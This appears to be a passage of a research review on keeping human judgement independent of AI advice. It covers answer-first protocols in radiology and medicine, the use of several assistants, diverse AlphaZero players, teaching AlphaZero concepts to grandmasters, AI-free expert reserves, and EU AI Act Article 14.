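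Independent human judgement matters most for open-ended work like this, because there is often no other way to tell whether the work is good. The reviewers' rejections show that experts can still recognise poor AI research. But the experts' opinions set the standard, so these tests can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the models. If reviewers gradually adopted the models' standards for good research, the models would score higher even if their research had not improved.

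## Ways to keep human judgement independent

The simplest way to stop reviewers from adopting an AI system's answer is to have them record their own answer first. This protects their judgement of the current case, but people who have learned from the system for years may write down its answer anyway. Other proposals would therefore change what people learn from, or keep some people away from AI altogether.

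### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing it, and could then change their diagnosis.

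| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the right answer is most reliable there. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, so the last row measures homogenization directly. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately agreed more with one another. But on findings where the AI was probably wrong, the gap in kappa almost disappeared (0.37 against 0.35), so there is little sign that they converged on its mistakes in particular.

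Answering first can also lead radiologists to overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI is right about 940 of 1,000 findings. By the rates in the table, radiologists who answer first would catch about 40 of its 60 errors, compared with 37 for the others, but they would also overrule about 56 of its correct answers, compared with 38. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how answering first can make people more independent without making them more accurate. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering first did not take longer.

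Accuracy is lost partly because people defend what they have written down. When the AI disagreed with a provisional diagnosis, the radiologists changed it only 5% of the time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, but experts also made less use of advice that was better than their own judgement.

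*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors were more willing to change their minds. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4, which compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, a three-point difference that could be chance, but they did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well doctors catch its errors.

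The AI was also supposed to form its own opinion, but the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that this influenced the AI's analysis. A doctor could then mistake their own opinion, repeated by the AI, for independent confirmation. The obvious fix is to give the AI only the case, save its answer, and compare it with the doctor's afterwards.

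A persuasive explanation can also undo the benefit of deciding first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made a decision and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong AI advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation without having decided first.

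In a study of writing, *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write at least three ideas first. The people who began alone produced more ideas, and their ideas were less similar to the model's, but they took about 24% longer. Some of the lower similarity was inevitable, because they wrote their first ideas before seeing any of the model's. The study also compared people's ideas with the model's, not with one another's, so it doesn't show directly that beginning alone keeps a group's ideas varied.

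None of these experiments shows whether answering first stops people from absorbing an AI's errors over months of use. Researchers could test this by adapting Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task, in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. If people who had always answered first made fewer of those mistakes once the AI was gone, answering first would protect what they learn as well as their immediate decisions.

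### Using several assistants

If using one assistant leads people toward the same ideas, using two different ones might reduce this effect. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, by Harsh Kumar and colleagues, reports two experiments on this approach.

In the writing experiment, people each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay. Some worked alone, some had either Claude or ChatGPT as a general assistant, and some had both, with a different role for each. For an argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave short comments, not drafts. The researchers used a model to extract the main points of each essay, then measured how similar those points were across writers.

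| | No assistant | One general assistant | Two specialised assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Using one assistant made the essays' ideas significantly more alike (p = 0.033). With two assistants, the ideas were almost as varied as with none. But the difference between using one assistant and using two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the experiment only suggests that a second assistant reduces this effect. Essay quality improved by similar amounts in both assisted groups.

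The two models in the pair also had different roles, so either the second model or the specialised roles could have preserved variety. Giving some writers two copies of the same model in different roles would help separate these explanations. If the roles alone can preserve variety, a single company's model might be enough.

More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one. The researchers also discarded about 41% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or writing too little, and suspect that many were bots.

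In the mathematics experiment, people solved problems, discussed them with AI characters, and then solved similar problems alone. The characters were a tutor and two classmates, one prone to arithmetic slips and the other to misunderstanding concepts. On the final test, people who had worked without AI got about 42% right, compared with 48% for those who had the classmates, 59% for those who had the tutor and 65% for those who had all three. Adding the classmates to the tutor made no significant difference, but the experiment had only about half the participants it needed to detect such effects.

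Practice with AI classmates who make mistakes might teach people to look for errors instead of accepting whatever an assistant tells them. But all three characters ran on the same model, GPT-5.2, and the classmates made only the mistakes the researchers had planned. If GPT-5.2 got a problem wrong, all three could make the same error.

A second opinion is another way to weaken one system's influence. In three randomised experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. The result was the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. Letting people choose when to ask another person sometimes prevented the increase in rejected correct advice.

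One model can also argue for both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers did better than people who didn't on questions where the model's own guess was wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The method also depends on the model arguing well for an answer it doesn't favour.

### Training systems to differ

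Consulting several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes, and the models in earlier studies of correlated errors often made the same ones. Developers could instead train systems to differ. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues did this in *Diversifying AI* (2023) with ten versions of the chess engine AlphaZero that share one neural network. A label in the network's input determines which of the ten it plays as.

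An ordinary AlphaZero player learns only from the results of its games. Nine of the ten players also received a reward for differing:

reward = λ × (result) + (1 − λ) × (reward for differing)

To calculate the second part, the researchers recorded how often each player had each type of piece on each square, and found the teammate with the most similar record. If d is the distance between the two records and L is a target distance, the reward for differing is multiplied by

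1 − (d/L)³

When two players are too similar, this factor is positive and pushes them apart. At the target distance it is zero, leaving only the reward for winning. Beyond that distance it is negative and pulls them back together, which stops them from becoming different by playing badly. The tenth player was rewarded only for winning.

The team was useful on puzzles that people had designed or collected because they fool engines. In a smaller version of the experiment, an ordinary AlphaZero solved under 4% of one set of 53, although Zahavy and colleagues note that humans can solve most such puzzles. It solved 96% after starting practice games from these positions, but only about 12% when it practised on one of two related positions and was tested on the other. KataGo had a similar problem with new versions of the ring attack.

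On another set of 200 hard puzzles, the team solved about 9% more than its best player. It chose among its players' answers using their own estimates, without knowing the solution. On the other four sets, the gain was under 2% or absent. The team did much better when a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten players had found the answer, so it often had the right answer available but failed to pick it. In a smaller version of the experiment, a team of different players also solved more than its best player did in the same number of attempts, so the gain didn't come just from trying more often.

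The team also beat an ordinary AlphaZero by 50 Elo points in matches, compared with 30 for its best single player. The players were strong in different openings, and the researchers used results from other games to choose the best player for each.

Zahavy and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn from such a team. The idea is plausible, because most of the ten players were stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, so learners could get variety without relying on a weak engine. But if every learner consulted all ten and copied the highest-rated move, their play would converge again. A coach could instead assign each learner a different player and have the learners compare conclusions later.

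Even this team's variety was limited. In 3,233 standard openings, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position. When they searched 250 times as long, the average dropped to 1.65. Players that place their pieces differently may still make the same errors. Researchers could measure the players' independence by calculating how often pairs of them fail the same puzzles.

Another kind of training partner could imitate people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes Maia, a chess engine trained on human games to predict the move a person would play. It has nine versions for players of different strengths, and each predicts best near the level it was trained on. Such a partner could make some of the human mistakes that players don't encounter when they train with ordinary engines. But Maia predicts common choices, so it is a better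 source of typical mistakes than of unusual ideas.

### Teaching ideas instead of moves

A player who understands why an engine's move works should be able to tell when a similar move wouldn't work. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four top grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

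They started with positions in which AlphaZero had compared a good line of play with a worse one. A neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that satisfies

v · z(good line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step of the two lines. Among the lists that do, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of its entries at zero. The result is a candidate for the idea behind AlphaZero's preference.

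To test whether each candidate idea could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the idea only if the weaker version then did better on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't express those ideas better than human games did.

Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles based on three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

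| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 25% | 47% |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With eight gains and two losses, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, so the improvement is much less certain than reported.

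The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. They had checked for a similar effect in the weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less. Giving some grandmasters random positions would provide the same check for people.

The scoring is a bigger problem for independence. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured agreement with the engine. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions players who considered AlphaZero's move but chose another. Their solutions counted as incorrect, just as if they had never thought of the move.

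The method also teaches reasons only indirectly. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but no explanation or name for the idea, so they had to work it out themselves. Their comments suggest they partly succeeded. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough that White can later sacrifice the queen, which would lose if the pawn had not moved.

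Researchers could test understanding better by showing players positions similar to that puzzle, but in which the crucial pawn has not moved, and seeing whether they reject the sacrifice. They could also use puzzles that AlphaZero gets wrong. A player who had learned the idea should do well on both, while one who had only learned to imitate AlphaZero would repeat its mistakes.

### Keeping some people or practice free of AI

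Some experts could form a reserve that avoids AI altogether. They would be unlikely to pick up its errors directly, and they could take over if a system failed. Comparing their answers with those of other experts would also show how far the others had drifted toward the AI's answers. No study appears to have set up such a reserve and measured whether it catches more of an AI's mistakes than other experts do.

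People who work without AI can perform much worse than those who use it. Korean Go professionals who couldn't use engines during military service showed no clear improvement while their colleagues got better. A clinic that screened 5,000 women without AI would find about seven fewer cancers, based on the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

The clinic could avoid this loss by giving every scan the normal AI-supported reading and having the reserve read scans separately, without seeing the result. All the women would still benefit from the AI, and the only drawbacks would be the extra reading time and any false alarms. The reserve could read a random sample to limit both. Cancers that only the reserve found would show which errors the AI and its users shared.

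Keeping the reserve independent would be harder. Its members would still talk to colleagues who use AI and read their papers, much as Go players without engines can copy engine moves from other people's games. Total isolation would make them worse experts, but the experiments with partly separated groups suggest that groups in occasional contact can keep different ideas. The reserve would also need willing members. A Go professional who gave up engines would probably lose more games, so someone would have to pay them to join.

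A less drastic option is for everyone to do some work without AI. This may preserve skill, although the colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people lose by using AI. It does less to correct shared errors, because people who have learned a mistake from an AI can keep making it when they work alone. Freestyle chess has the same limit, since players keep the judgement they learned from engines. Practice without AI would work better on cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, because people could then discover the mistakes they had picked up.

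### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

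Awareness may help a little. In the follow-up to Vicente and Matute's work, warning people about AI errors made them less likely to repeat those errors. But people who know about automation bias can still be unable to see a particular mistake, especially if they learned it from the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require overseers to differ from one another. The closest it comes is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both could still have learned to judge faces from the same system. A stronger rule could require companies to test overseers on the system's known errors and report how often they miss the same ones, without dictating how people train.

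### Which proposals have the best evidence

Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's is the method with the strongest evidence, because experiments with both working professionals and the general public have found that it reduces reliance on AI. But it helps people catch only slightly more errors, and nobody has shown that this improvement lasts.

Using several assistants comes second. Experiments give fairly convincing evidence about how second opinions affect reliance, but only one small comparison suggests that a pair of assistants preserves variety. AI-free work is third. Its drawbacks are better documented than its benefits, but there is good reason to expect people who haven't learned from a system to share fewer of its errors.

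Training systems to differ ranks fourth because it worked for engines but has not been tested on learners. Concept teaching was tested on people, but it ranks lower because they scored higher for agreeing with AlphaZero, which is a poor measure of independence. Article 14 ranks last because its duties have not yet taken effect, so there are no results to judge.
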